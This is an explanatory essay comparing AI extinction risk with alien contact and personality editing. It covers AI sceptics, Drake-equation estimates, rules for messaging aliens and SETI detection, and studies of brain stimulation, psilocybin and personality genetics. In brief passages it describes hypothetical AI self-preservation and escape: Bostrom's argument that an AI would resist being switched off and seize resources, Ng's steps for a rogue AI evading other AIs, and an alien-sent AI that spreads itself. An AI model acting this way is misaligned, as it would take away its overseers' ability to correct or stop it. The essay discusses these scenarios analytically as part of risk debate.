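# Do alien contact, personality editing and quantum weapons deserve as much attention as AI risk?

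## What does the comparison claim, and who has made it?

Hundreds of researchers, executives and other public figures have signed a warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could drive humanity extinct. Some critics compare this danger to an alien invasion. They point out that an invasion could also drive humanity extinct and that nobody can prove one won't happen, yet no sensible government puts much effort into preparing for it. They conclude that the AI warning deserves about the same response. Whether they are right matters because effort put into addressing one danger is mostly unavailable for another.

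The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning, the Statement on AI Risk, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that governments and others should treat the danger of AI causing extinction as "a global priority", as they should nuclear war and pandemics. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Sceptics replied that AI had missed earlier milestones, such as self-driving cars, and that AI companies gain when the public believes their products are more powerful than they are.

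An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be horrific but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. "AI risk" here means the existential kind, so it leaves out biased software and lost jobs. Many accounts of AI risk involve superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term famous with his 2014 book of that name. The expected value of an uncertain situation is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand. This is why someone can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want people to work on preventing it. The same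 reasoning brings alien contact into the argument.

### The argument and its two readings

Critics often make the comparison in a sentence or two, so a reader has to fill in the steps. They seem to have something like this in mind:

1. An AI catastrophe is possible, but nobody has shown how it would happen or that it is at all likely.
2. The same holds for an alien invasion and for various other remote dangers.
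3. Equally plausible dangers deserve equal attention, meaning research time, money, political effort and public concern.
4. So an AI catastrophe deserves no more attention than an alien invasion and the rest.

We can call this the parity argument. It concludes that AI and aliens deserve the same amount of attention, but leaves open how much. Adding the premise that aliens deserve almost none gives the conclusion the critics want, that AI deserves almost none either. But someone who thinks AI deserves a great deal of attention could accept that the dangers are equally plausible and conclude that aliens and the rest deserve a great deal too, and that the world has been neglecting them.

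Some people hold views close to this second reading. IBTimes UK has reported on campaigners who want governments to prepare better for what the astrophysicist Avi Loeb calls "cosmic neighbours", though it stressed that there is no confirmed evidence of an invasion. The physicist Stephen Hawking worried about both AI and aliens. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) covers his thoughts on both, along with his expectation that gene editing will produce superhumans.

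The third premise looks weakest, because how much attention a danger should get depends on more than its plausibility. A town might face the same small chance of a flood and of a meteorite strike, but its council would still build a levee before any meteorite defence, because levees work. The second premise is a factual claim that can only be checked case by case. The critics' own example, alien contact, is slightly odd to compare with AI, because aliens would come from outside and AI is something people make. It therefore helps to consider two human-made dangers as well: personality editing, which is the deliberate alteration of someone's character by drugs, implants or genes, and quantum weapons, which would exploit quantum physics in some new way.

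### Warp drives and Mars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab until 2007, argued on technical grounds against alarm about AI in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Wei (2014), in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, quotes the central passage, where Brooks calls it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, had let machines recognise a cat in a photograph, or infer from a rising temperature that something in a jet engine was about to fail. He thought that building a sentient mind with a will of its own was an enormously larger job, and that people who worried had confused the two.

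According to *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, an Undark essay by the science writer Robert Hart, Brooks compares fearing superintelligence now to noticing that combustion engines have become more efficient and deciding that warp drives, the faster-than-light engines of science fiction, must be close. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*, also warns that "think" and "intelligence" each have many meanings, which makes it treacherous to ask when machines will reach the human level.

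Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars in a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that people might be dying of pollution on a settled Mars hundreds of years from now, and that one could ask how anybody could fail to care. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now", and he gave the same reason for not working on stopping AI from turning evil. He expected evil AI to be hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and thought job losses were a bigger worry. In a shorter version for the question site Quora, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that such fears were already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom".

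These images support different claims. Ng's complaint is mainly about timing, since the steps to a crowded Mars are easy to list (land there, settle it, have children) but even the first hasn't happened. The warp drive comparison suggests that existing AI won't lead to superintelligence at all, because warp drives may be physically impossible and improving combustion engines would never produce one. A critic could be wrong about either claim and still be right about the other.

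The replies divide along the same line. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. Ng's Mars remark fits an objection under priorities that Yampolskiy calls "Too Far". Yampolskiy answers that nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If the safety work takes longer than building the system, we should be glad of the extra time and not wait to start. He also thinks an earlier arrival can't be ruled out. His answer is reasonable, but it assumes that useful work is possible this early, which Ng denied.

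Commenters in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI") disagreed about Ng's analogy between AI risk and overpopulation on Mars. One defended Ng as saying only that he could not see how to work on the problem productively. Another objected that working on Martian overpopulation today would be absurd, so the analogy makes AI safety seem somewhat absurd too. A third separated the question of how soon superintelligence might come from what he called the Hollywood question. He described the worried side's position on timing as modest, since it holds that, given the uncertainty, nobody should be confident of having all the time they need.

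MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that studies AI risk, credits Brooks with dispelling common myths about the state of the art. But it objects that discussion of Bostrom's book had become a vote on people's associations with the word "AI". Bostrom himself wrote in his preface, as Undark points out, that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Nor does it require a machine with malice or feelings. Hawking said, in a line reprinted by the World Economic Forum, "The real risk with AI isn't malice, but competence." An engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant has nothing against ants. Brooks's points about sentience therefore seem not to address Bostrom's argument, though his points about how far AI had come are relevant to it, if limited to the systems of 2014.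 One of Ng's examples is similarly relevant but dated. He described a translation program that had read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. Such evidence needs checking again whenever the systems improve.

### Ng's later position

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which followed the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, uses aliens where earlier versions of the comparison used Mars. Ng told the senators that most arguments for extinction by AI amount to "it could happen". He said he couldn't prove that AI won't kill everyone, but he also couldn't prove that radio waves leaking from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. This is a very clear statement of the first premise. He wrote that he had spoken with many of the most prominent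 people worried about extinction by AI and still saw no plausible path to it.

Ng then went beyond the comparison and estimated the probability of each step towards AI causing extinction within 100 years. A leading system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 chance in 1,000), other leading AI systems would have to fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the rogue system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million per century, or one such extinction in about a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. One worry is that the steps may not be independent. A system capable of evading every other AI is probably also better than average at obtaining weapons, so the third probability should be higher once the second step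 has happened.

Ng wanted Congress to give more money to agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, and to require them to work out realistic AI risk scenarios and estimate the chance of each. He made no such request about aliens. He may have expected the studies to show that most fears about AI are unfounded, but he still thought AI catastrophe worth paying officials to study, so his recommendations treat the two dangers differently.

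### Omaar's alien invasion

Hodan Omaar gave the fullest version of the parity argument in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published in June 2023, days after the Statement on AI Risk. The argument runs roughly as follows.

She begins with the signatories' belief that companies are close to building superintelligent systems that escape control, and that these might destroy humanity in pursuit of their own goals or simply outcompete it for land and energy. She objects that the signatories offer no evidence, or even an explanation, of how this would happen, and that people raise similar alarms whenever AI makes a big advance. She then concedes that a claim about the future is hard to refute, since something can be possible without being probable. So instead of trying to refute the signatories,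 she applies their reasoning to another subject.

Omaar compares AI risk to the risk of alien contact. Many astronomers think intelligent life probably exists elsewhere, given billions of galaxies and the thousands of planets already found around other stars. Distinguished people, most prominently Hawking, have warned that contact would be a disaster. Omaar argues that, by the signatories' logic, governments should immediately make alien invasion a global priority. But governments still explore space and let companies build better spacecraft despite the chance of an accidental meeting, and no world leader ranks defence against aliens with preparation for pandemics. She thinks this is sensible, and concludes that governments should not slow AI down either, but should put their political energy into helping AI improve health care, education and transport.

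Omaar argues by reductio. She takes the second reading of parity, finds it ridiculous, and infers the first. This works only if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter, and she gives two similarities. In both cases, experts think the dangerous thing could exist and eminent people have warned about it. In summarizing the AI case, she also mentions that the field is advancing rapidly while companies race each other, but she offers nothing comparable for aliens. The number of galaxies is relevant to whether aliens exist somewhere, but it is very little evidence about whether any are on their way.

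Omaar's complaint about missing explanations is also too strong. A one-sentence statement could hardly include one, but Bostrom's book had offered one nine years earlier, arguing that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That argument may not convince everyone, and it is not evidence that such a system will be built soon. Omaar's point about the burden of proof is stronger. If the only argument for taking a danger seriously is that nobody can rule it out, policy makers cannot distinguish it from many others. Yampolskiy repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI researcher asks why anyone should worry about superintelligence when nobody worries about black holes appearing in near-Earth orbit. Yampolskiy lists this among remarks too poor to need refuting. That seems a mistake, because elsewhere in the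 same survey he suggests that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against the sceptics, and the same arithmetic would apply to the black holes.

Omaar assumes, in the last step of the argument, that worry about extinction crowds out better work. Ng told the Senate much the same, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi has called talk of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting". Hart, in Undark, found that no evidence had been offered for the claim beyond its intuitive appeal. Hart suspected the opposite, citing a Cambridge centre for the study of AI's future that had raised $13 million largely through the work of a sister body known for its interest in extreme risks, though one centre is not enough to settle the question. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to the distraction charge that societies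 can manage several risks at once. That is true only as far as their budgets allow.

Some of the comparison's force may also come from the sense that both dangers belong in films. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists as a separate objection the claim that AI risk is fantastical and weird, and therefore implausible. Dejan Grba (2025), an artist and scholar, argues more carefully that vague theoretical assumptions and the temptation to profit from the turmoil around AI feed the speculation. The page *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a decent reply to the cruder version by pointing out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. He got the details wrong, with bombs that burned for days, but atomic bombs were later built. Plenty of other inventions in novels never were, so a danger's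 appearance in fiction is poor evidence in either direction.

### What a case about aliens would need

The most useful answer to the comparison predates Omaar's article. In about 2010–2011, members of an online forum debated whether the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI) deserved donations more than efforts against other existential risks did. A sceptic argued that the danger from AI depended heavily on the tools it could use, and that without advanced nanotechnology, an AI that attacked infrastructure might be little worse than a large solar outburst. A defender of the institute replied that going through the tools one by one was the wrong method, because a superior intelligence would find others that nobody had imagined. A chimpanzee who listed the ways humans might beat chimpanzees, and found none of them alarming, would have made the same error.

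The sceptic then asked why the same reasoning should not apply to aliens. If someone objects that there is no sign of them, one can always reply that they are hiding or communicating in a way we can't detect. This was a fair point, because an appeal to unknown possibilities that can answer any objection can be used to argue for any danger.

The defender accepted that one could make a case about superintelligent aliens, but whoever made it would also have to show why the aliens might plausibly arrive anytime soon and what anyone could do to prevent an invasion if they did. He thought progress in computing power, neuroscience and reverse-engineering the brain made it plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could arrive soon. His preliminary answer to what anyone could do about it was to work out how to build benevolent AGI. He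 knew of no answer to either question for aliens. He granted that a superior intelligence of either kind might defeat humanity by means we can't foresee, but he did not accept that aliens appearing out of nowhere is a comparable supposition.

The sceptic was not persuaded. He wrote that he had never claimed aliens were the more likely danger, only that unknowns can't carry that much weight, and he thought people overrated the power of intelligence in general. The defender conceded that it would count against him if nobody could think of a case in which superior intelligence would help an attacker. But he argued that the cases under discussion, nanotechnological, biological and cyber warfare, were all technological arms races and that intelligence gives a decisive edge in these.

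His two answers about AI were thin. AI has since advanced mainly by training large neural networks on vast amounts of data, and not by copying the brain, and "build a benevolent one" names an aim without a method. The demands themselves hold up better than his answers to them. They explain why two dangers that are equally hard to rule out might still deserve different treatment, and they apply to AI as strictly as to aliens. Add the sceptic's interest in the means of attack, and the severity that any expected-value reckoning needs, and there are four questions to ask of any remote danger:

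1. Is there a known way it could happen?
2. Is it getting nearer?
3. How bad could it be?
4. Can anything useful be done now?

Omaar's charge that nobody has explained the danger falls under the first question, as does Ng's remark that he sees no plausible path. Brooks's comparison with warp drives concerns the first and second questions. Ng's comparison with Mars answers the second and fourth, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other, since a danger can approach for years before anyone finds useful work to do on it. The questions are deliberately framed without probabilities, because it is disputed whether anyone can supply them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have used alien landings to argue that nobody can do so for AI, a claim that a later section examines. The next four sections apply the questions to alien contact, personality editing, quantum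 weapons and AI.

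## Could contact with aliens be dangerous, and is there anything to prepare for?

Aliens could harm us by coming here, in person or through their machines, or by sending harmful information. Neither would break any known law of physics, but both require that aliens exist, and much of the research on alien contact is about whether they do.

### Where is everybody?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations. Most estimates suggest that one civilisation could settle the whole galaxy in around ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has found a trace of any, a mismatch known as the Fermi paradox. People have suggested that other civilisations hide or destroy themselves,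 but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that such an explanation has to apply to almost every civilisation. If 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the other 1% would still leave the paradox unresolved.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think the paradox comes from treating guesses as knowledge. The expectation of a crowded galaxy usually rests on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

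N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those. Life appears on a fraction f_l of habitable planets, it becomes intelligent on a fraction f_i of those, and a fraction f_c of those produce a civilisation we could detect. L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. People normally put in one best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly. Astronomers know the rate of star formation to within a factor of ten or so, but the three authors estimate that our uncertainty about how often life begins covers at least 200 powers of ten.

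A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of intelligent life at any one star is the product of nine factors, and that all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of there being none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor were 0.06 instead, the expected number would fall to about 1, and a single factor very close to zero could be enough to leave the galaxy empty. When Sandberg and colleagues had a computer repeatedly draw all nine factors at random from the range, 21.45% of the galaxies came out empty. The average was still 100 civilisations per galaxy, because a few very crowded galaxies pulled it up.

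They then did the same for the real equation. When they drew each factor from other researchers' published estimates, they got about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When they drew from their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, they got a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even though the average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million. Seeing no sign of anyone else raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, and the 38% to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered too little to change the estimates much. The high ends come from the absence of any sign that anyone has ever settled our part of the galaxy.

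The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. They depend heavily on the paper's huge range for the rate at which life begins, and someone who thought that chemists knew more about this would get different numbers. The paper centres that range on a high rate, one origin of life per habitable planet, which works against its conclusion. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, it still gives a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The billions of galaxies in Omaar's article therefore settle very little, because the number of civilisations per galaxy could be almost anything, including nearly zero.

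### How soon they could get here

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate whether aliens are getting nearer to us. They call a civilisation "loud" if it expands fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the region it controls, and "quiet" otherwise. Their model of loud aliens has three unknowns: how often such civilisations arise, how fast they spread, and how steeply the chance of one arising increases over time.

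The last of these comes from the idea that evolution must complete several hard steps to get from dead matter to a civilisation, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps grows as the available time to the power n. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most civilisations ought to appear long after today, and we seem strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they control. This sets a deadline, so a civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared early.

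The paper estimates the speed from the absence of large altered patches in our sky, which slow expanders would produce. Very fast expanders would arrive soon after their light, so most places would have little time to see them coming. Loud aliens must therefore expand very fast, if they exist. From all this, the paper estimates that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

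Even if the meeting were equally likely at any time in the next billion years, its chance in any one century would be about 1 in 10 million. Ng gave the Senate the same figure for extinction by AI, so anyone who accepts both numbers should find the parity argument rather persuasive. But the model relies heavily on the date when one civilisation appeared. It also assumes that expansion is easy to see, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes, because machines might spread through space without leaving obvious signs. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence about whether aliens are on their way.

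Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, adds that we couldn't see a wave of machines travelling at nearly the speed of light before it reached us. But he too spreads its possible arrival over billions of years, so the chance in any given year is tiny. No trend, such as an improving technology, is increasing the danger from visits, and nothing suggests that it is greater this century than in any other.

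### What contact could do to us

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, considered about two dozen ways contact might turn out. They expect any aliens we meet to be far more advanced than us, because humans have had radio for only about a century and most other civilisations would have had it for much longer. The outcome would depend largely on what the aliens wanted. In a fight, we would almost certainly lose, and our civilisation might not survive.

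Selfish aliens might attack, enslave or even eat us. Eating us seems unlikely, because Earth's organic molecules may be the wrong shape for them to digest, and aliens who can cross interstellar space can presumably feed themselves. Even aliens with impartial ethics, who valued lives wherever they occurred, might destroy us. They might decide that our planet's resources could support more lives without us, or that a species that had damaged its own planet so quickly would become a threat to others.

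Aliens could also harm us without meaning to. They might bring a disease or an invasive species, or lose control of an AI or of self-replicating probes, which would then spread through the galaxy. Contact with a far superior culture might demoralise ours to the point of collapse, as has happened to some societies on Earth.

Contact could also go well, since friendly aliens might help us cure diseases or tell us how other civilisations survived their own dangerous inventions. The authors also suggest that civilisations which expand recklessly tend to exhaust their resources and collapse, so those still around to meet us may be more restrained. They give no probabilities for any of this, and warn that a long list of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. On severity alone, Omaar's comparison is fair, because the worst cases of alien contact are as bad as anything people fear from AI.

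Most of these outcomes lie outside our control. But humans decide whether to announce themselves, and what to do with any message they receive.

### Should we send messages?

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message to the star cluster M13, and a few more messages have been sent since. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) describes one that contains music and a scientific tutorial and will reach the planet Gliese 273 b in 2029. The paper says there have not been more serious attempts because many scientists fear that a hostile civilisation might be listening.

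In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev argues that we should send more messages, to break the silence and let our neighbours know that they are not alone. *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007) adds that searching for messages makes sense only if somebody sends them. This is a good point, since if every civilisation only listened, none would hear anything, however many there were.

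Hawking opposed sending messages to aliens, as did the Nobel prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle. The geographer Jared Diamond thought the astronomers who sent them were naive, because humans who discovered unfamiliar peoples, or chimpanzees and gorillas, had so often killed, infected or enslaved them. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a more formal argument, the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. In one version, Earth decides whether to broadcast, and a hidden neighbour who hears the broadcast can stay silent, reply or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the neighbour by removing a possible future rival. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The neighbour therefore strikes if it hears a broadcast, so Earth does best to keep quiet.

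This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that a friendly exchange has no benefit and an attack across light years has no drawback, although Naudé himself notes that an attacker might give away its own position. If the benefit of talking or the drawback of attacking were large enough, the neighbour would no longer strike.

Deliberate messages may reach aliens who would otherwise never have noticed us, which weakens another possible defence of sending them, that it is too late to hide. Radio and television have been leaking into space for about a century, and Baum and colleagues note that aliens within 100 light years could in principle have picked up the earliest broadcasts. But according to the estimates that Sandberg and colleagues collected, our ordinary emissions could be detected from about 60 light years away, and a special transmission like Arecibo's from somewhere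 between 100 and 4,800.

Turchin thinks the dispute is about a minuscule risk. He argues that a civilisation already expanding as fast as physics permits can't come any sooner because it hears from us, and one that has already reached us doesn't need our message. His argument leaves out civilisations that stay at home or expand slowly, which a message might provoke. Caution seems better for now, mainly because nobody can recall a message once it has gone, whereas waiting a few decades matters little when a reply might take centuries. Baum and colleagues suggest a compromise in which we carry out a formal risk analysis first, start with simple mathematics and leave out human biology (past messages have described our DNA).

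### A message that is itself harmful

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that a malicious civilisation would find it far cheaper to attack us with a message, which travels at the speed of light, than with a fleet. We might need computers to display and understand a complex message, and they contend that nobody could be certain of having made it safe. They advise anyone who wants to avoid the risk to destroy such a message.

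Turchin describes how aliens might attack through a message. It starts with a beacon to attract attention, then uses pictures to teach a language, then promises advanced technology as bait. It ends with the design for a simple computer and a program to run on it. The program is an AI that learns quickly, keeps its senders' goals, and uses Earth to send out more copies of the message. Turchin ranks this risk far above invasion, and thinks we are most vulnerable between building our first computers and building our own advanced AI.

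This danger has the clearest mechanism of the alien dangers, since every stage resembles things people already do with computers. It still needs a sender, and no one has found one. It also needs people to build the machine and run the program, and they could refuse. Turchin replies that if many people can download the message, someone will probably agree to do it. That seems right, and it makes the rules for handling a detection more important than they might first appear.

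### Comet 3I/ATLAS

The most prominent recent claim of alien technology concerned 3I/ATLAS, which a survey telescope in Chile spotted on 1 July 2025. It was the third object astronomers had seen enter the solar system from interstellar space. Within weeks Avi Loeb had drafted a paper on whether it was a probe. According to BGR's *New Studies Can Explain Why Comet 3I/Atlas Isn't An Alien (Probably)*, he calculated a 0.005% chance that an object would pass so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and noted that the Sun hid 3I/ATLAS from Earth when it was closest to the Sun. International Business Times UK's *NASA and SETI Dismiss Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS 'Alien Intruder' Claims* adds that he pointed to the presence of nickel without iron, as in some industrial alloys. Loeb conceded that an artificial origin was unlikely, but thought the stakes were too high to ignore.

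His percentages are less impressive than they look, because he chose the odd features after seeing the object. Almost any comet has something about its path that would have been very hard to predict. NASA concluded from the observations of 20 missions that this was a comet. Marshall Eubanks's team used two spacecraft to measure how far it strayed from the path gravity alone would produce, and found the same pattern that escaping gas produces in other comets.

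Astronomers also checked the comet 3I/ATLAS for radio signals. NDTV's *Is Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* reports that a search with the Green Bank Telescope ruled out transmitters down to 0.1 watts, about a tenth of the power of a mobile phone. The lead researcher, Benjamin Jacobson-Bell, had expected to find nothing but said that they "would have been remiss not to check." *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reported another unsuccessful search in June. The radio searches would have missed a silent probe, but such a probe would also have had to imitate a comet's gas and motion. The American government has also released two batches of once-secret files on unidentified sightings. Geekspin's *Top scientists warn never to reply to alien contact* describes them as old FBI records and unidentified military footage, but unexplained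 footage is not evidence of alien visitors.

### The rules for a detection, and what they leave out

Since 1989, astronomers have had agreed principles for announcing a detection in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced on 5 June that it had ratified the first major revision in over 15 years. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) gives the draft as it stood the previous September. Under that draft, discoverers should get other organisations to check the finding with different instruments. If the finding is confirmed, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place. New Atlas' *It became too easy to shout 'aliens', so SETI changed its rules* reports that the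 ratified version keeps the independent checks and the rule against replying.

The principles are voluntary, and the draft leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement. It expressly excludes messages that people send before any detection, so Zaitsev's supporters could follow every rule and still transmit. Under the draft, discoverers should also publish any information in a signal and store the data in at least two places. This is sensible if the main worry is secrecy or a hoax, but Hippke and Learned recommend the opposite for a complex message. The draft has no specific rule for a message that might be dangerous.

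People can do useful work on these gaps now. Lawyers and diplomats could write the missing procedure for replies and propose one for first messages. Computer scientists could work out how to study a suspicious signal on isolated machines, and who should have access to it before publication. These precautions wouldn't give the certainty that Hippke and Learned ask for, but they would be much better than letting anyone download the signal. Naudé also wants more research on the Fermi paradox, which would cost little and might show how much of the other work is worth doing. His proposal to speed up AI development as insurance against alien AI is harder to accept, because it would hasten a danger that could be close in order to guard against one that may be a billion years away.

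None of this needs many people. When Garrett and colleagues asked for comments on their draft, they wrote to just over 350 researchers and other experts, and 30 replied. A somewhat larger group, with regular telescope time and a little help from governments, could probably do everything on the list. A large defence programme would probably add little, since nobody knows what it would be defending against and any attackers would probably be far ahead of us technologically. A confirmed signal would be a reason to reconsider, because we would then know its direction and perhaps its distance.

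## Can human personality be edited, and how bad could the results be?

Personality editing is easier to study than alien contact because doctors already change people's personalities, sometimes by accident. Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods) and openness to experience. It is much less clear whether anyone could shift these traits in a chosen direction in large numbers of people.

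### Electrodes in the brain

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgically implanted electrodes send a current to a chosen region of the brain, relieves the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some Parkinson's patients have developed hypersexuality after the operation and others have become more apathetic. Patients differ about whether such changes are welcome. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* quotes one who called the operation "a second birth" and another who said "I no longer feel like myself". In many cases, however, nobody notices any change.

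Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argue that ethicists built a large debate about personality on very little evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that ethical claims should match the evidence, but doubt that the trials Gilbert wants could show whether stimulation directly causes personality changes. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and motivation, and so can cutting medication, which patients often do after surgery. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the research's general weaknesses.

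Gilbert seems to be right about the literature. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of work, found 77 relevant publications. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar pieces, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 reported original quantitative data.

Surgeons also use brain stimulation experimentally to treat psychiatric disorders, where the purpose is to change the patient's thoughts and behaviour. Some people with obsessive compulsive disorder describe the result as becoming more themselves, according to *Becoming more oneself?*. So electric current can probably alter character in some people. But nobody has shown that surgeons can strengthen or weaken a chosen trait in a healthy person, and each attempt would need a separate brain operation.

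### Drugs

Drugs would be far easier to give to large numbers of people. The most striking results come from psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, gave two doses to 20 patients whose depression had resisted treatment. Three months later, they scored lower on neuroticism and higher on extraversion. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the drug's effects from those of the accompanying psychological support or the passage of time.

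*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) analysed a better test, which randomly assigned 59 depressed patients to psilocybin or escitalopram, a common antidepressant. After six weeks, neuroticism had fallen by 0.63 with psilocybin in the paper's statistical model, and by 0.38 with escitalopram, according to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*. *Catalyst for change*, a review of psilocybin trials, points out that the personality changes in the two groups did not differ significantly, so these figures do not establish that psilocybin is more powerful. Both groups still had lower neuroticism after six months.

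It is also unclear how much of this was a change in personality. Neuroticism questionnaires ask about sadness and worry, so almost anything that relieves depression will lower the score. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* compared doses of 10 and 25 milligrams with a placebo, and found no meaningful difference in personality after 8 or 85 days. The evidence on openness is mixed too. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* describes a research group that found more openness six months after psilocybin in a study without a placebo, but no significant effect after one month in a later placebo-controlled trial.

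Drugs can shift personality test scores, at least in people who are ill, but the evidence that they can reshape a healthy person's character is weak. People also tend to report becoming calmer and more sociable, which isn't the same as becoming more obedient.

### Why genes are a poor handle on personality

Twin and family studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 30–60% of the variation in personality (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025, *Personality Genomics*). In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers linked personality to individual variants, including one in a gene that regulates serotonin, but nearly all of those findings failed to replicate. They therefore give little reason to think that a geneticist could change someone's character by altering a few genes.

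*Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), published in *Nature* on 2 September, is the largest search so far for genetic variants linked to personality. It combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait, and found 1,260 variants associated with the Big Five. "There is no single 'personality gene,'" lead author Ted Schwaba said in *New study finds the DNA of personality is linked to life outcomes* (DeJong, 2026). An earlier version of the research, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), estimated that about 16,000 variants affect each trait. One copy of a typical variant identified for extraversion would move an average person from the 50th percentile of that trait to the 50.35th.

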